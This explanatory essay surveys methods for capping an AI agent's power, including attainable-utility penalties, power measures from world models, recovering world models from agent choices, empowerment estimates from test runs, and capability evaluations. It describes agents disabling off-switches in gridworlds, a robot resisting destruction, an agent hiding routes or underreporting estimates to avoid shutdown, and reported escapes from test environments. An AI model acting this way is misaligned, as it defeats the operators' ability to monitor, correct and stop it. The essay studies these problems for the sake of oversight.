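Turner introduced the method in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, in which every expectation comes from the agent's own model. The agent calculates each attainable utility over a fixed number of steps, averaging over the observations its model predicts. The auxiliary goals are all the computable ways of giving a history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. After a shutdown there are no more observations, and every goal gives a score of 0. No computer could evaluate all of these goals, and the versions Turner has run use only a few.

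By the post's first theorem, "no free attainable utility", any action that changes how well the agent could do on its main goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes how well it could do on at least one other goal. To prove this, suppose the action raises the attainable score on the main goal. The agent already has full control over its own future actions, so the gain must come from making some high-scoring observations more likely. Any other goal that also gives those observations a high score becomes more attainable too, and at least one such goal exists among all computable goals. For example, if the purchasing agent makes it more likely that supplies arrive by Friday, it also makes it more likely that it will see a delivery note by Friday. The argument for a lower attainable score is similar.

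With the full set of goals, an agent therefore can't improve its prospects without incurring some penalty. The theorem doesn't establish how large that penalty is, and Turner grants that it is not enough to show that every objectively impactful action receives a meaningful one. The theorem also doesn't cover a short list of auxiliary goals, which may omit the goal for which the agent's prospects change. And because the penalty measures changes in the agent's own expectations, an action that opens a route missing from the agent's model can leave every term at zero.

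### Raising the budget slowly

To set the size of the penalty, Turner imagines a device that makes one paperclip on request. At each step the agent estimates how far using the device would change its attainable utilities, and that change is the unit of impact. A plan then scores

main utility − (sum of penalties) / (N × unit)

where N is the impact budget. Main utility lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing costs nothing, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 is always worse than inaction. The agent therefore never chooses an action whose impact it expects to exceed N units. Earlier penalties stay in the sum while the agent keeps acting, to stop it from spending the same budget again and again. This comes close to a cap on predicted change.

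The designers start with a tiny budget N, raise it slowly, and stop as soon as the agent is useful. Turner's reason is that nobody knows which plans a larger budget allows until someone tries it, and an agent with bad aims can do little with a small budget.

The procedure relies on the agent's estimates of impact, as two invented plans show. A reasonable plan has a main utility of 0.5 and an impact of 1 unit. A disastrous plan has a utility of 1 and an impact of 100 units. The reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing when N passes 2, and the disastrous one overtakes it only when N passes 198, so designers who raise N in small steps can stop well before the disaster. But if the agent predicts an impact of only 1.5 units for the disastrous plan, that plan becomes better than doing nothing at N = 1.5, before the reasonable plan does. Raising N slowly then doesn't help, because the disastrous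 plan is the first one the agent carries out.

Turner also reports Abram Demski's objection that the scheme invites people to abuse it through greedy reasoning. By 2021 Turner shared much of this worry. He said on the AXRP podcast that even with a correct impact knob, competing firms would each turn it up a little more, and he expected someone to turn it too far. He still saw practical uses, such as keeping a robot from breaking things, but was less excited about the method for handling very advanced systems.

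### The argument from foresight

The best argument for using the agent's own predictions starts from a remark in the 2018 post that an agent working towards a goal should take only actions that its model predicts will make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. If the purchasing agent doesn't know that the exchange exists, it may buy vouchers for its job, but it can't be buying them to reach the exchange. A penalty for the hidden route would then penalize the agent for a motive it doesn't have. If the agent does know about the exchange, whatever makes the vouchers attractive as a source of power also raises its attainable utilities, so the penalty grows with the attraction. A penalty based on somebody else's model would miss the motive entirely if that model omitted a route the agent knew about.

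The match should also survive improvements in the agent, because the agent's own model updates as the agent learns. An outside model would have to keep up with a system that may learn faster than its builders do. Turner applies this to self-improvement. He conjectures that as soon as an agent's model shows that an upgrade would help with its task, it also shows that the upgrade would help with many other goals, and the penalty becomes large. People would not have to notice the danger first and tell the agent that it is bad.

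This view seems right for an agent that chooses by consulting a single model. But it requires the same predictions to drive both the choice and the penalty, and trained systems don't have to work that way. A system can pick up a habit in training because the habit earned reward, without predicting anything. Turner said on the podcast AXRP that the approach doesn't address "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective its designers trained it on.

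The argument also concerns only what the agent aims at. An agent that can't foresee an accident pays nothing for causing it.

### Options the agent discovers later

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with the same model as the operator, which doesn't include the exchange. Its self-estimate is 0.275, under the cap of 0.4. On Monday it buys some vouchers, and the penalty for opening the way to the exchange is zero. On Wednesday a seller mentions the exchange in an email, and the self-estimate rises to about 0.725, though the agent has only read the email.

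The penalty still doesn't register the jump, because Wednesday's baseline is doing nothing from Wednesday on, and an idle agent would keep its vouchers and new knowledge. This is defensible for a penalty on motives, because the agent had no bad motive on Monday. But a cap must also cover what the agent could do after it learns more, and Monday's estimate was wrong about that. The operator could require a new estimate before every action and stop the agent on Wednesday. This would work if the estimate is honest and is checked after the agent reads but before it trades. It would still come too late for anything the operator had allowed because of Monday's estimate, such as a bigger budget.

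A well-calibrated agent can allow for routes it doesn't yet know. If it thinks a web search has a 10 per cent chance of finding a seller of computing power, and that such a seller would deliver with probability 0.7, its chance of getting computing power is at least 0.07, rather than zero. This is a sensible average over whether the search would find a seller, but an operator who wanted to keep the chance below 0.1 would approve the agent on that basis, and in one case in ten the search would find a seller and the agent's chance would be 0.7.

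Turner considered an agent with wrong expectations, under the heading "Bad Priors". A person who wants to shut the agent off has to spend one turn taking out the off-switch before pressing it, so the agent can always disable the switch first. The agent wrongly expects that the person will probably leave it running, and it does nothing. Then it sees the person take out the switch. Its model now predicts shutdown with near certainty, so doing nothing would leave it with almost no attainable utility, and disabling the switch would restore a great deal of it. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore large, and the agent lets the person shut it off.

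The method copes well with this error, but the error is easy to handle. The news arrives before the agent acts and lowers the baseline, so the agent is penalized for holding on to power. News of the exchange, by contrast, raises the baseline, so the agent can hold the same power without penalty. The agent in "Bad Priors" was also wrong only about what the person would do, and knew all along what disabling the switch would achieve.

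In the same post, Turner leaves open the question of how likely inaccurate models are to allow high impact. He leans towards "not very likely", because an agent with a terrible model probably can't do much unless someone puts it close to means of great impact. He also conjectures that AUP is harder to make work and less robust for less intelligent agents, which won't model how their abilities to achieve different goals are related, and that it becomes fully robust some time before human level. These two ideas are compatible if agents that predict poorly can also do little, but that condition fails if an operator gives a mediocre agent access to a company's payment system. How well present systems predict their own abilities and whether a capable agent could game the penalty are both empirical questions. Turner listed gaming as a risk in 2018 and later revised his formulas to address it.

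### Gridworlds with dozens of states

The 2018 post reported first trials in small gridworlds, where some agents planned with access to the simulator and others learned their values from experience. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues ran a fuller experiment on five grids. The agent had at most 20 steps, and at each step it could move in one of four directions or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters secretly deducted 2 if it caused the side effect that grid tested. The five side effects were shoving a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

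The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random score between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. One agent learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 runs, exploring at random for the first 4,000. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid and used only the first agent's learned values for the auxiliary goals. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each grid.

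| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning with a perfect model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, learned values only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
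| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Random goals were enough to protect both crates and people, even though they contain no information about either. In the crate grid, it took only about five. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals increase and decrease together.

The learning agent failed the off-switch test for a reason that matters to any self-estimate. In that grid, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Under an auxiliary goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling the switch is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty is based on the difference between these values, which is 1, but the real choice is between staying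 on and shutting down, a difference of 250. The planning agent avoids the mistake because it compares waiting until the ninth step with disabling the switch first and then waiting. That comparison requires a model that can simulate future steps, which a table of learned values doesn't provide.

None of these agents faced a missing route. The planners had perfect models, and the experimenters scored the learner in the same small grid where it had practised. The results support the claim that accurate predictions plus this penalty produce restraint, but they don't show what happens when the predictions are wrong.

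### The Game of Life

SafeLife is a set of test environments built on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread far. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments like theirs. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in worlds with billions of states.

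This agent had no simulator to plan with and learned all of its values. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, collecting images of its surroundings. A neural network trained on these images learned to compress each one to a single number, which became the reward for the one auxiliary goal. A second network then learned, over a million steps, how well the agent could do on that goal. Finally, the agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps with the penalty applied, as the penalty's weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Side effects were measured as damage to patterns of green cells, which neither the main reward nor the penalty referred to. The baseline was an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

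| Task | Side effects, against no penalty | Task reward, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

A simpler rule, which penalised any difference from the starting picture, protected the green cells better in two of the static tasks. But in the task where cells appeared at random, it usually left the agent with no reward.

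The method relies on the agent's own estimates, and it failed under some settings. Richer auxiliary goals were harder to learn, and agents that used them tended to do more damage. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the reverse of the gridworld result. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

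The network that supplied the penalty stopped learning before the agent began its 3.9 million steps of training on the penalised reward. What the agent learned during those steps could shape its behaviour without changing its estimate of its options. The penalty therefore did not draw on everything the agent had learned, even though both networks belonged to the same agent.

### Language-model agents

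No published experiment appears to have penalized a language-model agent for changes in its own attainable utilities. The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the attainable utilities with other scores. In a test on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with moral choices, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for its value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty and similar qualities. The penalty for an action was the total difference between the five copies' ratings of that action and their ratings of a baseline, the action with the fewest moral violations.

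In one game, the unpenalised agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another game, the same target cut the rate from 30 to 8.2 per cent, and the agent kept 76 per cent of the reward. These are good results for oversight by weaker models, but the ratings measure only how an action looks at the time, not what the agent could achieve afterwards.

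Overman and Bayati also tested the original kind of penalty in a gridworld, with exact auxiliary values for eight species that the agent could harm on its way to a goal. The species were dense in summer and sparse in winter. They compared a fixed λ of 0.2 with a λ that rose after each harmful step and fell after each harmless one. On one 70-step summer run, the agent with the fixed weight did more harm than the agent with the adjustable weight (88 against 61) and stood still for longer. On a winter run it did less harm (19 against 55), but it once waited 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells, against 36. A weight that suits one season can therefore be wrong in the next even when every prediction of attainable utility is exact, which is a problem for a plan to find a safe budget once and keep it. The adjustable weight requires someone to observe the harm after it happens, and Overman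 and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

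## The view that the estimate needs a world model the agent does not control

An operator who relies on an agent's own predictions has to trust the system the cap is meant to restrain. Even an agent that predicts well might report low estimates if high ones would get it switched off. On the second view, the estimate should therefore come from a world model that the agent can't alter. People can build such a model themselves or try to recover one from the agent's choices.

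### Power in bits from a given model

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham show how to calculate power from a world model, first in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and then, in August 2026, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their robot has no task of its own and tends to choose actions that increase the long-term power of the humans around it. They measure the power of people, so using the same calculation to cap the AI agent's own power adapts their method.

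In the 2026 version, a goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a person holds a train ticket, and every state belongs to at least one goal. The first step finds a success figure C for each goal g from each state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ × E[C(s′, g)]

Here s′ is the next state, and C is 0 if the world reaches a final state outside g. Like discounted reachability, C is the probability of attaining the goal, marked down by γ for delay. The second step combines the goals:

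power(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can be sure of attaining whichever of k goals they pick has log₂ k bits of power. Further steps combine these figures across people and times, giving extra weight to those with the least power.

They derive this form from a list of requirements, one of which is that power should add up across unrelated parts of life. A person with four sure options at work and eight at home has 32 combinations, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits, and only a logarithm makes power add up this way. Another is that reliable options should count for more than unreliable ones, so ζ has to exceed 1. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes give a sum of 2, or 1 bit, while four outcomes that each succeed half the time give a sum of 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits.

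For the six-state purchasing agent, the adaptation would treat each state as a goal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent follows the best policy for each goal. In the operator's model, which lacks the online exchange, the sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62, or 1.39 bits. Adding the exchange to the model raises the sum to 4.59, or 2.20 bits.

The method's model of behaviour and its exponent both need changing before it suits a cap. For people, C comes from a model of how they really behave, including habits, mistakes and social norms, but a cap needs the best policy, as in the figures above. With ζ = 2, a one-in-ten chance at each of 100 goals adds only 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the sum, the same as a single certain goal. That makes sense for a person who wants to make plans, but an operator who fears every one of those 100 outcomes would do better with ζ = 1, which adds 10.

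The goal of raising human power also cannot replace a limit on the agent. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might gain more power than it gives away, for instance by doing research whose results only it can understand. In one of their worked cases, under most parameter settings, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because people who rely on its help would permanently lose it.

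### What a built model has to get right

The 2026 paper calls training a world model difficult and leaves it out of scope. It also defers estimating power in worlds too large for backward induction. The 2025 paper includes a learning method and a test in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the measure can track a person's options in a world this small. Heitzig and Potham were less certain that the robot's training would always converge.

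In these papers, the robot plans with the same model that supplies the power estimates. An operator who wanted to check the agent would need a separate copy of the model, and would also need to train that copy separately to guard against the agent's own errors.

Heitzig and Potham mainly warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to wishful thinking. The 2026 paper mentions the choice of goals and the level of detail as places where this could happen, and singles out the model of human behaviour. The warning also applies to a cap on what an agent can do, but the error runs in the opposite direction. The convenient error for a robot that should empower people is to overstate what people can do, while for a developer who wants to release an agent it is to understate what the agent can do. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that stops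 adding detail once the agent passes its check will tend to stop too early.

People are probably the hardest part of the world to model. The purchasing agent's chance of getting a stranger to do a day's work depends on how strangers respond to its messages. A model of shops and prices doesn't include that, and a persuasive agent could get responses that earlier programs never got. The estimate can also become out of date because someone relies on it, as when an operator trusts a low estimate and gives the agent a larger budget.

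*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a separate world model to check an AI system's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* lists this among several proposals that need an accurate predictive model of an agent and its environment to verify that plans are safe. Verification is stronger than testing a sample of cases because a proof can cover every sequence of actions in the model. But even a correct proof about the operator's six-state model would not cover the exchange, because the model leaves it out.

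Richens and colleagues see the need for such a world model as a major obstacle, because they think it reasonable to expect that AI systems will learn to act in complex environments faster than people learn to model them. AI systems can already solve some prediction problems, such as how biological molecules fit together, in fields that people cannot yet model. This objection is weakest where people designed the environment themselves. People can realistically model a closed computer system with 30 permitted commands, but not a marketplace full of strangers.

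Even if the objection holds, a built model has the advantage that anyone can inspect it. When somebody finds a missing route, correcting the model once improves the estimate for every agent the operator runs.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

If capable agents know more about the world than the people who model it, the operator could try to use that knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that an environment's transition probabilities can be recovered, within a margin of error, from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. Their algorithm does this by giving the agent goals and observing its first action, without access to the agent's training or internal workings.

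The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It must also make the same choice whenever it is given the same history and goal. On every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The proof uses only a small set of these goals.

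Suppose a questioner wants to know the probability that a trade of vouchers for computing time succeeds, which is really 0.7. Suppose also that the agent can always get back to holding vouchers for another try. The questioner gives it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then make ten trades of which at most k succeed
- press a blue button, then make ten trades of which more than k succeed

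The agent can't influence how a trade turns out, so its only real decision is which button to press, and that decision shows which result it treats as more likely. If k is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, and a perfect agent presses blue. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, and it presses red. The questioner raises k from 0 until the agent switches to red, which happens at 7, and divides by the number of trades to get 0.7. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.65.)

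The method works even with quite poor agents. With a failure rate of 0.5, an agent has to do only half as well as possible. It could then switch only at 6, 7 or 8, because any other choice would give it less than half the best chance. The estimate would still be between 0.6 and 0.8.

For a true probability p, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten trades and the button make a goal of depth 21, since each trade takes two sub-goals and the button takes one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the expression under the root is 0.42/(20 × 0.5) = 0.042, so the error is at most about 0.20. The table gives the bound for other depths and failure rates.

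| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 2,001 therefore reveals the probability as precisely as a perfect agent does at depth 201. When the failure rate is small and n is large, the error falls faster than this bound does. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next step reveals nothing. If all its actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about them.

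The bound is much less helpful for rare events. Suppose a trade works only once in 200 attempts, and the questioner asks about 100 attempts. The probability of no successes is 0.61, so the agent presses red from the start and the procedure records a probability of zero for the trade. That estimate is off by only 0.005, but an agent that can repeat the trade 1,000 times without penalty will succeed at least once with probability 0.99. A tiny error in one transition can therefore make the estimate miss a route that is almost certain to work. To detect such a route, an operator would have to ask about far more attempts than the agent could make in practice, and the agent would have to be competent at goals of that depth.

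Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random action, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm still recovered a reasonable model. Deeper goals improved the model only until the algorithm had extracted what the agent had learned. For the agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in a probability fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. For the agents with 500 steps, the error levelled off at 0.155.

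### Whether the recovered model can support a cap

Richens and colleagues see their result as a possible answer to the obstacle they describe. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is also when an operator most needs it. This is an advantage over a fixed model built by people, but the theorem's assumptions rule out many of the uses an operator would want.

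The agent has to pursue the goals the questioner gives it. The experiments guaranteed this, because each agent worked out the best plan for whatever goal it received. An agent with its own aim could press the red button whenever a question concerned the exchange, and the algorithm would record every trade there as impossible. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, explains that nobody can infer both an agent's goal and its world model from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that thinks the exchange is useless can give the same answers as one that wants to hide it.

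Checking the agent's competence is circular. The failure rate compares the agent's success with the best possible success in the real environment, and calculating the best possible success requires the transition probabilities that the procedure is supposed to supply. An operator can test how often an agent succeeds at a task, but not how often the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues could measure their agents' failures because they had generated the environment themselves.

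The assumptions about the environment also fit a marketplace poorly. A purchasing agent can't see a seller's stock or read a competitor's email, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts. The agent also can't always return to an earlier state. In the six-state example, no trade leads back to cash. The questioner looks only at the first button, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the ten trades, but they must be possible. If the agent could never regain its vouchers, both halves of the goal would have zero probability and its choice would be uninformative.

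The number of questions is another limit. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the questioner halves the range of k each time, a goal with 100 attempts takes about seven questions per probability, or about 14,000 in total. Software can ask that many, but the number grows with the square of the number of states, so a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts would require too many questions to ask. Real agents may also answer the same question differently at different times. Levine lists a version of this difficulty as an open problem for an earlier theorem, which recovers causes and effects from agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Nobody has worked out how many experiments that method needs when each answer is a random sample of the agent's behaviour.

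The questioner also has to choose which starting state, action and result to ask about. An operator who has never heard of the exchange won't ask about trades on it, even if the agent knows them well. Levine raises the related question of whose variables a recovered model uses. Two models could make the same predictions while dividing the world into different concepts, and mathematicians have so far found only some conditions under which one set of concepts must translate into the other.

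A questioner can partly get round this by asking about the result instead of the route. The red button could stand for a fair coin landing heads, and the blue button for obtaining computing time by any means. An agent that presses blue is acting as if its chance of obtaining the time were at least about one half, and repeating the choice with differently weighted coins would narrow the figure down. This method would cover every route the agent knows, including ones the questioner cannot name. However, it goes beyond what Richens and colleagues prove, and it depends even more directly on the agent's good faith. It is close to asking the agent for a self-estimate, except that the agent answers by choosing instead of reporting a number.

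Even an honest agent can know more than its choices show. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might learn a good model and still fail at tasks because it plans badly, so their algorithm may miss part of what the agent knows. Methods that read a network's internal activity could find such knowledge. This gap matters for a cap because attaching a better planning program to the same agent could quickly turn that knowledge into options.

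### When the builders share the agent's blind spots

A recovered model can't correct the agent's ignorance. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent chooses near-optimally according to its own world model, the algorithm returns that model, whether or not it matches the world. If the agent has never come across the exchange, the recovered model won't include it. The levelling-off in the experiment is a mild case of this limitation.

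A model that people build separately might include what the agent has missed, depending on where the builders got their knowledge. In an invented example, the builders' model and the agent's model each lack 10 per cent of the conversion routes in a market, and the operator takes the higher of the two estimates. If the gaps are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the routes are missing from both models. But the builders and the agent may have learned about the market from the same websites, or the builders may have used a similar AI system to write their model. If the agent's model lacks 60 per cent of the routes that the builders' model lacks, 6 per cent of all routes are missing from both.

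Keeping the world model out of the agent's control protects against dishonesty even when the agent and the model's builders have the same blind spots. An agent that hides what it knows can lower its own estimate to any figure, but it can't delete a route from a model that other people maintain. The model still lacks the 10 per cent of routes its builders missed, but the agent didn't choose which ones.

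If something like the seller's email reveals a route that neither the agent nor the builders knew, the outside model's estimate won't change. Builders who want to narrow the gap need sources that the agent and its developers haven't already used, such as fraud investigators or people who trade on obscure exchanges for a living. More records of the agent's past purchases would help less, because they leave out everything it never tried.

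## The view that outsiders should measure options by testing the agent

The main reason to have outside auditors run the agent and record what it manages to do is that a real market contains the online exchange even if no one's model includes it. The auditors need the agent and a place to run it, but they don't need to know what it believes or list the routes open to it. If the purchasing agent comes across the exchange during a test and trades vouchers for log-in details, the auditors learn about a route that neither they nor the operator knew.

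Testing also lets auditors rely less on the agent's own predictions. An agent that underestimates how persuasive it is may still talk a stranger into doing a day's work, and the auditors can count that result. Other auditors can repeat the test to check the measurement.

Choosing where to run the agent brings back part of the problem, because auditors usually test in a copy of the environment and somebody has to decide what the copy includes. A copy of the market that omits the exchange has the same gap as a world model that omits it. Testing in the real market closes the gap, but any harm the agent does there is real. Agents can also get out of the copy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Anthropic's Claude models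 likewise got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded runs

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, turn a record of test runs into a single number. Their method, EELMA, estimates *effective empowerment*. The usual definition of empowerment takes a maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions, whereas effective empowerment depends on the actions the agent really chose:

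effective empowerment = average of log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

The average covers the states, actions and later states that occur when the agent follows its own policy. The later state comes a random number of steps after the present one, and a discount factor makes shorter gaps more likely.

Suppose the purchasing agent spends its cash on vouchers in half of its runs and on paper in the other half. If it buys vouchers, it is on the exchange at a chosen later moment with probability 0.8, and if it buys paper, it never is. The overall probability that it is on the exchange at that moment is 0.4, so a run in which it buys vouchers and is there contributes log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. The average over all runs is 0.61 bits.

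In a small world, an auditor could get these probabilities by counting. Counting fails with text, because "you have 2 vouchers" and "two vouchers remain" would count as different states. EELMA deals with this in five steps:

1. The testers run the agent many times and keep the text of every observation and action.
2. A program draws samples from these runs, each made up of an observation, the action that followed it and an observation from later in the same run.
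3. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers. A small network compresses the list, so that different wordings of the same situation tend to end up close together.
4. Further networks learn to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains later observations from other runs. They learn to do this from the present observation alone, and also from the present observation and the action together.
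5. The program subtracts the score without the action from the score with it, and averages the difference. The more an action helps to identify what came later, the higher the result.

The calculation uses no goals or rewards. The testers do give the agent goals during the runs, but only to make it behave in varied ways.

Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on text versions of two small games, where they could also compute the answer directly. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. They used four disks, which can be arranged in 81 ways. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculations, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order.

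They then had a language model reword the observations. In the grid, direct counting now had a root-mean-square error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA. The Tower of Hanoi was harder. In one comparison, rewording lowered EELMA's average estimate to 0.025 bits when the true figure was 0.295, and underestimates are the dangerous errors when empowerment is being capped. Song and colleagues also asked a language model to rate empowerment from a definition and a summary of the runs, and its figures were 10 to 25 times too high.

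### Empowerment and success at tasks

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general ability, so they compared it with the performance of four models on four sites from WebArena, a set of copied websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. On the code-hosting, forum and shop-administration sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though each site had only four models to compare. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 or less for simpler measures such as the variety of pages an agent visited.

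The reward in these comparisons is discounted, so an agent that takes longer to finish a task earns less for it. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, compare differently on raw completion rates.

| Site | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o3 | Empowerment, GPT-4o | Empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Forum | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
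| Shop administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |

On three of the four sites, o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o but took more steps, and its empowerment was lower on all four. A cap on empowerment would therefore restrict GPT-4o before o3, which is the wrong order for an operator who cares about what an agent can eventually get done. The same cap would also mean different things on different sites. GPT-4o had higher empowerment on the shopping site (0.69 bits) than on the administration site (0.46 bits), but its completion rate was lower on the shopping site.

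EELMA needs a manageable amount of data. Song and colleagues used 1,600 runs in the grid and 800 in the Tower of Hanoi to compare agents. On WebArena, they used between 105 and 187 scored runs per model on each site, plus further runs on tasks written by a language model. The estimates stabilized after about half of the data. Training EELMA typically took about four hours on one graphics processor, and on WebArena it added about 5 per cent to the resources needed to collect the runs. Song and colleagues expect that harder environments and longer tasks may need more data.

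### When empowerment and success part company

Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning limited performance on the shopping site. In a typical task, the agent must find the price range of a certain printer. It can reach every page it needs and still get the arithmetic wrong, so more control over the site doesn't help.

On the forum site, the model Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 43 of its 106 runs it left the copied site for outside pages, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard this as a distortion, since the control was genuine but irrelevant to the task. For an operator with a cap, the result is closer to a success, because the measure rose when the agent reached places its testers didn't mean it to go.

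EELMA also failed on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, and this failure had no upside. With airline customers, EELMA ranked three sizes of Qwen2.5 in the expected order, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits. With retail customers, where the models completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models made up many invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message, and EELMA counted the variety of error messages as influence.

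One experiment bears directly on conversion routes. Song and colleagues removed the automatic log-in from the shop-administration site, so the agent had to find a user name and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, although nobody had told the program that passwords mattered. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can be because it is the difference between two approximations. For the same reason, it is not a reliable bound in either direction.) GPT-4o-mini never logged in, so an auditor who had only its runs would have had no valid log-in to score.

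Effective empowerment depends on what the agent did, which can be far less than it could do. Suppose the purchasing agent buys vouchers in 1% of runs instead of 50%. The exchange is still just as available to it, but its effective empowerment falls from 0.61 bits to 0.06. If it never buys vouchers, its effective empowerment is zero. Its empowerment by the usual definition is 0.62 bits in all three cases, because that definition uses the most informative mix of actions.

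The instructions an agent receives can make as large a difference. When Song and colleagues left out the request to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In a separate comparison, the agents fell further below the theoretical maximum as the experimenters added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment misses indirect influence over what others believe and decide. It would therefore miss much of the purchasing agent's chance of getting a stranger to work for it.

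### Capability evaluation as an upper bound

To find out the most an agent could do, testers have to get it to try. In a capability evaluation, they try to do this in four steps. They choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity, elicit the best performance they can, and extrapolate from it to the real situation.

For the purchasing agent, the measure might be the number of outside accounts it gets into per month. The proxy task could be a simulated market with 40 accounts belonging to invented companies. The testers spend a week improving the agent's instructions, giving it tools and training it further. Their best version then gets into three accounts in a one-week trial, or about 13 a month, which the auditor doubles to 26 to allow for error.

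The figure of 26 is an upper bound only if two inequalities hold:

real agent in the real market ≤ tested version in the real market ≤ extrapolated figure

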